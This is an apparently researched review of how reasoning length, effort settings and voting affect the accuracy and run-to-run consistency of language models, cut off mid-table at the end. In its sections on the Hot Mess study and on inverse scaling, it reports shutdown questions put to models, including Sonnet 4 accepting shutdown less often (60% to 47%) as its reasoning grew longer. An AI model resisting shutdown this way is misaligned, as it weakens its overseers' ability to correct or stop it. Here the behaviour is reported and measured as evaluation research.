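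The results are less encouraging at 2,048 people, where the model at high effort scored 94.0% on the original wording but only 65.0% on the reworded version. Without reasoning, the two scores had been within a point of each other. More effort greatly improved accuracy on the original wording but slightly reduced it on the reworded version. The model used about 15,000 reasoning tokens per question on the original and 16,600 on the reworded version, and no answer was cut off.

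Length may not be the only cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed how they reversed statements. In the shorter lines, they reversed a block of statements about the people at one end, while in lines of 2,048 people they reversed each statement with a probability of one half. All effort settings received the same questions, so the comparison between settings still holds. The test also measures how well a model handles long inputs more than how well it handles long chains of inference, because a model can identify the person at the front as the only one whom no statement places behind anybody.

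At 2,048 people, the model on low effort gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time, the highest rate at that length, but had the lowest accuracy. GPT-4o also combined high agreement with low accuracy on the hardest GAIA questions. The published correction for chance implies that about nine in ten of the low-effort answers were the same word. On the reworded questions, the low-effort model wrote an average of only 910 reasoning tokens, a quarter as many as on the originals.

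A limit on length can also reduce reliability when the reasoning is sound. Jiang and Zhai ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with reasoning on and at most 24,000 tokens per answer. When it finished both versions of a question, its answers matched 99.9% of the time and were almost always correct. But it often ran out of tokens, and when unfinished answers were counted as disagreements, the match rate was 75.4%, not much above the 72.1% with reasoning off.

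### Reasoning on and off across rewordings

The earlier Qwen3 models, which have a switch for reasoning, allow the same check on other kinds of question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini rewrite questions from four standard tests. Automatic checks discarded rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with those checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. Each model answered every wording with greedy decoding, so the results concern consistency under rewording. Reasoning was either on or off.

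GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows results for six sizes of Qwen3, with reasoning off before the arrow and on after it. The third column is the chance that, for two randomly drawn wordings of a problem, the model gets one right and the other wrong. The fourth, calculated from the other two, is that chance divided by the highest value possible at the same accuracy.

| Parameters | Accuracy over all wordings | Chance that two wordings differ | Share of the possible maximum |
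|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 58.3% → 78.4% | 0.23 → 0.16 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| 1.7 billion | 77.4% → 85.4% | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.46 → 0.48 |
| 4 billion | 85.6% → 90.9% | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| 8 billion | 87.0% → 91.0% | 0.11 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| 14 billion | 89.0% → 91.1% | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.46 → 0.43 |
| 32 billion | 88.9% → 90.5% | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.46 → 0.47 |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the last column hardly changes. Higher accuracy leaves less room for differences between wordings, and those differences shrank in proportion. The 32-billion-parameter model is also far more consistent than the smallest one, and nearly all of that difference is likewise associated with accuracy.

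Users still benefit from the gain in consistency, whatever its source. Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, a counterpart to pass^k for rewordings. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised this share from 62.3% to 72.8% on GSM8K and from 75.5% to 94.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But someone who knows how much a higher setting raises accuracy on such problems can predict most of the gain in consistency.

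### Does it matter whether the answer can be worked out?

Jack and colleagues attribute their result to the type of question. They think longer reasoning reduces variation in mathematics because separate attempts can converge on the one correct answer, while a request for software recommendations has no such answer. The results for logic, mathematics and the dilemmas fit this explanation.

Reasoning doesn't always make a model more consistent, even when each question has a single correct answer. SimpleQA, another test in the rewording study, asks for obscure facts, which a model either remembers or doesn't. Faghih and colleagues measured how often the result on the original wording (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the most common result across all wordings. Reasoning increased this mismatch at four of the six model sizes, for example from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32-billion-parameter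 model. That model's accuracy was about 4% with or without reasoning, because reasoning could not supply facts the model lacked.

Much of the change on SimpleQA was between guessing and declining to answer. With reasoning off, the smallest model declined 90% of the original questions. With reasoning on, it declined only 38% and answered 61% incorrectly. Its mismatch rate rose from 9.1% to 28.4% because it attempted some wordings of a question and declined others. It had been more consistent with reasoning off because it declined nearly every question, which doesn't help anyone who wants an answer.

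TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, is a partial exception to the link between consistency and accuracy. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original wording from 47.4% to 72.9% and cut its mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0%. As a share of the maximum possible given the model's mix of right, wrong and declined answers, the chance that two wordings got different results fell from 0.25 to 0.18. This share fell from 0.35 to 0.21 for the 4-billion-parameter model and stayed at 0.24 for the largest model. Some models may therefore have gained consistency beyond what accuracy explains. However, the two conditions did not cover the same questions. The 8-billion-parameter model has 382 questions with reasoning off and 262 with it on. If the missing questions were hard to grade, the rest would look more consistent even if reasoning had no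 effect.

The ReasonBENCH sweep is harder to explain by the type of question. A model can work out the answers to number puzzles, programming problems and college science questions, yet higher effort did not reliably improve the scores or narrow their spread. If consistency mostly follows accuracy, the spread should change little when the scores change little, as Potatmitis and colleagues report. Measuring variation within individual problems could test this much more precisely than the variance of whole scores, but the team left that analysis to future work. They already have ten runs on 509 questions at each setting, about twice what the power calculation in the previous section called for.

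## Why do longer reasoning traces go with less consistent errors?

Longer traces probably go with less consistent errors because models tend to reason longer when they run into trouble. Giving a model a larger budget doesn't have the same effect, and may make its errors slightly more consistent. Most of the evidence comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program study. The team wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically, so they measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run.

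### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose each run has an error of 0 if its answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. On a question with success rate p, the average error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The squared bias, (1 − p)², is the squared distance between the average result and the correct one. The variance, p(1 − p), is the spread of single runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all the questions in a test divided by their total error. For a single question graded this way, it equals p.

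| Success rate | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the last, total error falls to an eighth of its initial value, but error-incoherence rises from 0.20 to 0.90. Variance also falls, but much less than bias, so high error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model is unreliable. Under right-or-wrong grading, error-incoherence is the chance that a rerun would correct a wrong answer.

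Over a whole test graded this way, error-incoherence equals m(1 − ICC), where m is accuracy and ICC is the intraclass correlation. If a model becomes more accurate while its ICC stays the same, its error-incoherence rises.

Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for programming tasks, where each unit test either passes or fails. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, they used a similar split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They repeated the analysis with the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and found the same patterns.

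### Longer traces across questions and within them

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four choices), MMLU (general-knowledge questions), SWE-bench (real software issues that an agent has to fix), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 runs per question.

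The researchers first grouped the questions by average trace length, or by number of actions for SWE-bench, and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. For Qwen3, the rise was nearly identical at every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

Questions with longer traces were also harder, as accuracy generally fell with length. Models from different companies tended to reason longest on the same questions, although the difficulty labels people gave the GPQA questions predicted length poorly. If ICC stayed the same, lower accuracy would reduce error-incoherence, so the rise in error-incoherence is not a side effect of the formula. A plausible reason is that many errors on easy questions come from false facts the model has learned, which it repeats on every run, while on hard questions it often guesses.

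To remove the effect of difficulty, the team split the runs on each question at their median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, but average accuracy differed little between the halves.

Errors can become less consistent at the same accuracy if the wrong answers are more varied. For one multiple-choice question, the Brier version of error-incoherence is

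[1 + p − c(1 − p)] / 2,

where c is the chance that two wrong answers match. This assumes that each run picks a single option. If p is the same in both halves, the longer runs can only have a higher ratio if c is lower, meaning that their wrong answers are spread over more of the options. Another possibility is that accuracy is equal only on average, and the longer runs have more questions with a mixture of right and wrong answers.

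A split at the median length can also hide differences in accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared traces for the same question using finer divisions by length. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct trace, and lower for much shorter and much longer traces. A median split would put some of the more accurate lengths and some of the less accurate ones in each half.

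The within-question result has other possible explanations. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the four options, whereas a long one could be made for any of them. The difference would then come from the question, not from a problem in the long traces. The prompts also varied between GPQA and MMLU runs. Each included one of ten random sets of example questions, with three runs per set, and some sets may have led to both longer traces and different answers. The SWE-bench runs didn't vary in this way but showed the same pattern.

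### What happens when the budget itself is raised

The team also raised the budget directly, from low to high effort on OpenAI's models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens on Sonnet 4. Accuracy on GPQA improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The change in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between long and short runs on the same question.

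Even a slight fall is interesting, because higher accuracy alone raises the ratio. With the larger budget, the model may have always solved questions it had previously solved only sometimes, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from questions it always failed. That would be a gain in reliability beyond the gain in accuracy. But the ratio would also fall if the model gave the same wrong answer more often, which wouldn't help users.

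Wrong answers match more often when reasoning is switched on. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3 eight times per problem on five tests, with reasoning on and off. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On GPQA's hardest subset, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the one with 32 billion. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that produced at least two errors in both modes. The chance of a match still rose in all nine cases with enough problems to compare, though the estimates for individual tests are imprecise.

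Extra reasoning doesn't always lower error-incoherence. In Jiang and Zhai's logic test, error-incoherence rose sharply because reasoning removed almost all the errors GPT-5.4 had been repeating.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

A run's length partly reflects how well it is going, whereas a budget is something the user changes for every run. Longer traces could therefore go with less consistent errors even if raising the budget didn't make errors less consistent.

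Two runs of the same physics problem can differ in length because one finds a suitable method at once, while the other makes an algebra mistake, gets a number that isn't among the options and starts again. The longer run's final answer is harder to predict. A larger budget gives both runs room to check their work and makes the second more likely to recover. Average length then goes up and errors may become more consistent, but the longest traces at that budget still come from the runs that had trouble.

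This account fits the results, but nobody has demonstrated the mechanism. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces, relative to trace length. This frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher frequency went with higher error-incoherence. A forum post, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, suggests instead that information from early in the text loses its influence as the text grows. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the model decides, to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results.

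The budget effect may also be small because a higher limit often adds little reasoning. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens on short decision problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used between 116 and 118 at all three limits, because the service that passed on the requests converted each limit into an effort level. Reasoning length can naturally vary between runs by much more than these increases.

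One result counts against treating length purely as a symptom. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) compared long traces that the model R1-32B produced on its own with traces that the researchers forced it to extend. Accuracy was similar in both groups, at about 54% for traces of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47% to 48% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. If forced length does as much harm as natural length, length itself may be part of the problem. But only 312 natural traces exceeded 8,000 tokens, too few to establish a five-point decline within that group. The comparison also measures accuracy rather than consistency, and forced extension differs from a higher effort setting, which normally lets the model end its reasoning on its own.

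### Averaging several runs

Averaging independent runs reduces variance in a predictable way. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each giving a probability for all four options. They averaged these probabilities over ensembles of up to 32 answers, then measured how much ten ensembles with no answers in common differed from one another.

Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, and bias, measured with the Brier score, did not change. Statistical theory predicts exactly this for independent runs. In the middle row of the table above, averaging 32 runs would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.0075 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to about 0.04. Total error would fall from 0.40 to 0.17, but no number of runs could bring it below the squared bias of 0.16. (Majority voting follows different arithmetic, because it picks one answer instead of averaging probabilities.)

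Averaging is much harder for an agent acting in the world, because after sending an email or deleting a file, it usually can't go back and try 31 more times.

### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that error-incoherence rises with task length but disputes the Anthropic team's conclusions. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post argues that neither case is much evidence about whether a powerful AI could pursue a harmful goal.

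Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the ratio is meant to describe what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. He would also prefer the model with tiny bias, because its rare failures would be less likely to serve one consistent goal. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The team then revised its blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence" where its conference abstract had "incoherence".

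The effect of model size is more disputed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence on MMLU fell for easy questions and stayed flat or rose for the hardest, though the team calls the trend on the hardest questions noisy. The team also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function step by step. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but their error-incoherence rose because bias fell faster than variance. According to the LessWrong post, errors became more consistent with size, or did not change, in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but called the link between error-incoherence and reasoning length "extremely robust".

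*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the study's raw data and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. The two findings are compatible because, when a model becomes more accurate, its reruns can agree more often even while a larger share of its remaining errors varies between runs.

Graham and colleagues also point out that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. This matters most for the safety questions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run, though the Hot Mess team chose this example for its high variance. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions intended to exclude both causes and asked each one 20 times. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94%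 of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues did not test whether consistency changed with trace length.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Hägele and colleagues note that the models in the Hot Mess study date from the summer of 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated its three comparisons on models released in 2026, but some newer results suggest that the pattern may differ in later models.

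In newer models, correct answers sometimes have longer traces than wrong ones. *HyperLogic* (2026), a test of logical reasoning in Chinese, divided its questions into three groups by difficulty. Claude Opus 5's correct answers had longer median traces than its wrong ones in every group. In the hardest group, the medians were 73,400 tokens for correct answers and 9,500 for wrong ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models, wrong answers had the longer traces only in the easiest group. These figures compare different questions within each group, so they don't show how longer runs of a question differ from shorter runs of the same question. They also measure accuracy, not consistency. Still, they suggest that on very hard problems, a short trace may be a stronger sign of error than a long one.

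The errors of 2026 models can also be highly repeatable. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applications. They made two sets of documents for each question and answer, and compared each model's results on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to fail on the second set if it had failed on the first, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely.

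These ratios partly reflect differences in question difficulty, so the chance of a repeated failure is easier to interpret. Given Gemini's overall error rate of about 23%, the published ratio implies that it failed again about 76% of the time after failing once. Its error-incoherence would be roughly 0.24, and the same calculation gives about 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Exact reruns would probably give lower figures, because changing the documents can add variation. On mortgage questions like these, running Gemini again would therefore correct at most about a quarter of its errors. Toles and colleagues did not vary the reasoning budget.

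## When does longer reasoning make answers worse, and are they then consistently wrong?

Longer reasoning makes answers worse mainly when a request contains irrelevant material that looks relevant. Models differ widely in how much this affects them, and on ordinary benchmarks extra reasoning seldom makes answers worse. When a question contains such a distraction, a model will probably repeat most of its wrong answers on a rerun, though distractions seem to make reasoning models change their answers slightly more often.

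### Tasks designed to expose the problem

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for inverse scaling, where a model's results get worse as it reasons for longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The simplest task is counting. Each question names two things, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The distractors are statements about numbers in 2,500 questions and snippets of Python code in another 2,500.

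In a second task, the model predicts a student's grade (0 to 10) from data on study, sleep, exercise and stress. In the real data, study hours correlate strongly with grades (0.73), while several other features hardly correlate with them. The third task is 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which dozens of clues determine who sits where and likes what. The team also used 15 sets of safety questions, for example about how the model feels about being unplugged.

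The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they told the Claude and open-weight models to use about a given number of tokens, up to 16,384, and to use all of them, while for OpenAI's models they changed the effort setting. Second, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy at each rank. Every question appears at every rank, so hard questions aren't overrepresented among the long traces. Otherwise they would be, as in *When More Thinking Hurts*, where 78% of R1-32B's naturally long traces came from the two hardest of five difficulty levels.

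### How two games became 26

One counting question mentions a board game and a video game. It also gives a 13% probability that they are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a friend's opinion that the total is probably even and very unlikely to exceed 38. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working and answered 2.

With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the same model first wrote that there were at least two games, and soon after that the answer might simply be two. It then treated the exact percentages as possible clues, tried to derive an even number below 38 from them, and got 26 by multiplying 13 by 2. Later in the trace it returned to the plain reading and wrote that two games satisfied every condition. It then went back to the percentages and answered 26, calling the multiplication "the most logical calculation".

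The model reached the right answer more than once in the trace before abandoning it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies this kind of failure by finding where the correct solution first appears in a trace and tracking whether further reasoning keeps or loses it. Gema and colleagues saw the same back-and-forth in other traces, and they also saw a tendency to use every piece of information in the prompt. That tendency is sensible when all the information matters, as in most textbook exercises.

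The grade predictions went wrong in a similar way. For a student whose real grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In the longer traces, Opus 4 focused on the student's nine hours of daily exercise and short sleep, and gave less weight to the 6.2 hours of study.

### Which models got worse

The table lists the models with a clear decline. For accuracy, this means a drop of more than two percentage points with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

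| Task | Longer because of the instruction | Longer by natural variation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, number distractors | All three Claude models | All three Claude models, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, R1 |
| Counting, code distractors | All three Claude models | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 |
| Grades, no examples given | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini, R1 | Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
| Logic-grid puzzles | None | All nine |

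Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with number distractors, and to about 80% with code distractors. R1's accuracy fell most steeply. With five number distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%.

OpenAI's o3 was steady on the number distractors and improved with more reasoning effort on the code distractors, but it had its own weakness with trivial questions written to resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the birthday paradox and start on the complicated solution. Adding distractors to these questions raised accuracy, most of all for o3, probably because the extra text hid the resemblance.

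On the logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how Gema and colleagues varied its length. Instructions to reason for longer improved accuracy for four models and clearly hurt none, but when the models chose their own length, longer runs were less accurate for all nine. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set the length themselves. But runs also grow longer when a model is having difficulty, as with the incoherent long runs in the previous section, and comparing runs of self-chosen length can't distinguish between the two explanations.

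The counting results are better evidence that longer reasoning itself makes answers worse, because the Claude models got worse when the team changed only the instruction. An order to use every token might suggest that the question is harder than it looks, so the team also tried a milder prompt, which told models they didn't have to use the whole budget. All three Claude models still got worse on the number distractors.

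On the grades task, the decline disappeared in every model except o3-mini when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades as worked examples.

### Where longer reasoning did no harm

Accuracy stayed almost flat for Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three standard sets of school arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. It also stayed flat on a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added. The reasoning traces on these problems were shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the models may not have reasoned long enough to go wrong. Distractors from unrelated fields, such as remarks about the philosophy of perception, lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about two points.

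The team also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier competition that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. More reasoning mostly left accuracy on these tasks unchanged or improved it, so longer reasoning evidently doesn't always hurt on tasks where larger models do worse.

Trends on most of the safety questions were flat or noisy too. One exception, which the team examined closely, was a set of 953 questions about being switched off. The share of answers in which Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72% to 76% and R1's stayed between 71% and 72%.

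### Distractors in realistic material

Models are more often given irrelevant search results than asked to count two games among five statements about probability. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 existing tests. Passages written to resemble the question without helping to answer it did the most harm, cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

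Lee and colleagues report inverse scaling here as well, with accuracy falling as traces got longer. But they also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Distractors can therefore cause both long traces and wrong answers, even if the length itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

A plausible mistake in someone else's work can also distract a model. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Raising Qwen2.5-3B's budget from 10 tokens to 8,192 lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 85.5% on a harder variant of GSM8K. The added errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the working and accepted the result. But on a test of pronoun resolution, the longer budget raised another small model's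 accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

### What has changed in newer models

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CaveBench*, found that higher reasoning effort improved one recent model's accuracy and reduced another's. Each question shows seven images from inside a simulated physics apparatus, and the model must name the hidden controls applied at each of six steps, with credit only for a completely correct sequence. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

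If each model answered each question once per setting, chance alone would produce a drop like Gemini's only about one time in fifty. The cause is less certain. Lin and colleagues suggest that with extra effort the model may attend to more details in the images and misread them. But the initial limit on output tokens was the same at both settings, and a follow-up call completed some of the answers, so some of the loss may come from reasoning that reached that limit.

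The results for single devices are much weaker evidence, because each device had only ten questions. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on pendulums and fell from 70% to 50%, a difference of two questions, on an apparatus that shows stress as coloured patterns.

In four other tests from 2026, scores mostly rise or stay flat as reasoning effort increases. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects and tracing paths. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests models on words like "this" and "here", whose reference depends on context.

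| Test | Model | Change in effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | Lowest to highest setting | 77.0% → 84.3% |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | Low to xhigh | 95.0% → 95.6% |
| Word meanings | Grok 4.3 | Low to high | 93.1% → 92.9% |
| Visual tasks | GPT-5.5 | None to xhigh | 2.4% → 10.6% |
| Context-dependent words | GPT-5.2 | None to xhigh | 15.6% → 94.2% |

On the visual tasks, Claude Fable 5 did no better with 31 times the spending per question, because the models were failing to get the right evidence from the image. On the test of context-dependent words, however, more effort lowered accuracy in three cases: Claude Opus 4.6 from high to max, Gemini 3 Pro from low to high, and Gemini 3 Flash from medium to high.

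The fourth test, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), measures scientific judgement in agents that run experiments. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Newer models may make better use of long reasoning. However, none of these four tests includes distractors, and nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models on Gema and colleagues' original tasks, so it is unclear whether the latest Claude models would still count two games as 26.

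### Do the wrong answers repeat?

The fall in accuracy to 87% on the counting task could come from a model like System A, which always fails the same questions, or one like System B, which fails at random. Gema and colleagues ran every question three times at each budget, which would be enough to tell the two patterns apart, but their curves show only accuracy.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured accuracy and consistency. He wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to a second version of each. He asked for an explanation in half of the runs. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available.

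The passage lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by up to 27 points, and barely changed for the other. Akimitsu measured consistency as 1 minus one-fifth of the number of times a model changed its answer over the five runs, so a score of 1 means five identical answers.

| Models | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with passage | Effect on consistency score |
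|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | −0.015 |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | +0.009 |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | +0.017 |

Akimitsu concludes that a model with no reasoning mode settles on one wrong answer, while a reasoning model's answers vary. The direction of the difference is statistically clear, but the effects are tiny. When each problem is asked five times, a fall of 0.015 means one extra change of answer for roughly every 13 problems, and a rise of 0.017 means one fewer for roughly every 12.

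The overall level of consistency matters more to a user than these differences. With the passage present, the average consistency score across all 38 models was about 0.87. If the score counts changes from one run to the next, consecutive answers differed only about 16% of the time. Since 54% of answers were wrong, at least 69% of wrong answers must then have been followed by the same wrong answer. The same calculation gives at least 60% for the clean problems. On that assumption, errors under distraction were mostly repeated, at least on average across the models.

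Temperature may explain part of the contrast between the groups. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 keep sampling even when the temperature is set to zero. If the passage lowers the probability that every model assigns to its answer, a model that samples will change its answer more often, while one that always takes the most probable token may not change its answer at all. The group without reasoning also has only five models, none of which are in the other groups, so the comparison does not show what reasoning does within one model.

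Models that reason by default used about as many reasoning tokens with the passage as without it, so the passage did not work by making them overthink either. In this study, the passage misled models at an ordinary reasoning length, which is a different failure from the one in the counting task.

Other evidence on whether reasoning scatters errors is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, rose steadily as they added up to ten distractors per question. Higher entropy should make reruns diverge more. But the Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested gave only 0.43 to 0.65 times as many distinct answers to open-ended problems with reasoning on as with it off. Those problems had no planted distractors, and repeating the experiment with distractors would be the most direct test of Akimitsu's conclusion.

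Long reasoning can also reinforce an error within a single trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined 14 models answering factual questions from memory. It describes traces in which a model starts with a wrong answer and keeps inventing details to support it. If a model starts with the same wrong answer on every run, more reasoning of this kind will produce that answer each time, with a longer justification.

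### Finding an error and outvoting it

Someone who knows the right answer can easily find a consistent error. If a model always fails on a question, one test run is enough. If it fails one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The failing questions may also share a visible feature, as with System A's tax returns. Here the feature is irrelevant percentages, which the user can remove.

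Consistent errors are harder to find for someone who doesn't know the right answer, because there is no disagreement between reruns to warn them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where a greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning.

Voting fails on such errors for the same reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each gets 10%, and a vote among 101 samples will almost certainly return the right one. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, that answer gets 60%, and the vote is right only about 2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for questions on which voting does worse than a single sample.

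Reading the answer carefully may not reveal the error either. In the economics study, the passage hardly changed how often a model's final answer followed from its written reasoning (85.9% without it and 84.6% with it). Accuracy also fell most on the problems the models had rated easiest, which a reviewer is probably least likely to check. Deleting any passage that seems irrelevant and asking again is a better test than repeating the same question. If the answer changes, at least one of the two is wrong.

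## Do voting and best-of-n make results repeatable?

Majority voting makes results more repeatable on almost every question, but more accurate only where the right answer is already the most common one. How repeatable best-of-n is depends on the checker that picks the answer. With a perfect checker, accuracy and consistency across reruns both approach 100% as n grows, on any question the model can sometimes solve, but if the checker is flawed, extra samples may leave the results unstable or make them consistently wrong.

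### What 25 votes do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a system takes a vote among 25 samples. The vote is right if at least 13 samples are right. This happens about 85% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 15% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Consistency improves equally in both cases. Two single runs give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two votes agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.74. With 101 samples per vote, that rises to about 0.96.

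On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, voting leaves accuracy at 50% but raises the intraclass correlation from 0.04 to 0.48. Accuracy therefore explains none of the gain in consistency. In the tests described earlier, higher effort settings rarely improved consistency beyond what accuracy explained.

Voting also helps System B, which has an 80% chance of solving each question. If the questions have two possible answers, a vote among 25 samples is right more than 99.9% of the time, and pass^5 rises from 0.33 to almost 1. System A gains nothing, because its runs never differ.

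Voting needs many samples when the two answers to a question are nearly tied. At a success rate of 52%, two 25-sample votes agree only 51% of the time, and a vote needs about 1,700 samples to be right 95% of the time. These near-ties limit how fast consistency improves over a whole test. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two single runs disagree, with one right and the other wrong, on 33% of questions. The rate falls to about 11% for two 25-sample votes and about 6% for two 100-sample votes. Halving the disagreement takes four times as many samples, whereas averaging a model's probabilities, as in the o4-mini ensembles, halves the variance with only twice as many.

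### Why accuracy can fall with more votes

On most tests, voting helps with some questions and hurts with others. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) calls a question easy if the right answer is more probable than any wrong one, and hard if some wrong answer is more probable. More votes push accuracy toward 100% on easy questions and toward zero on hard ones. Average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added, because accuracy on very easy questions stops rising while accuracy on moderately hard ones keeps falling.

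The table shows a test with two possible answers per question. A single run has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest.

| Samples per vote | Accuracy | Chance that two votes agree | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.73 | 0.42 |
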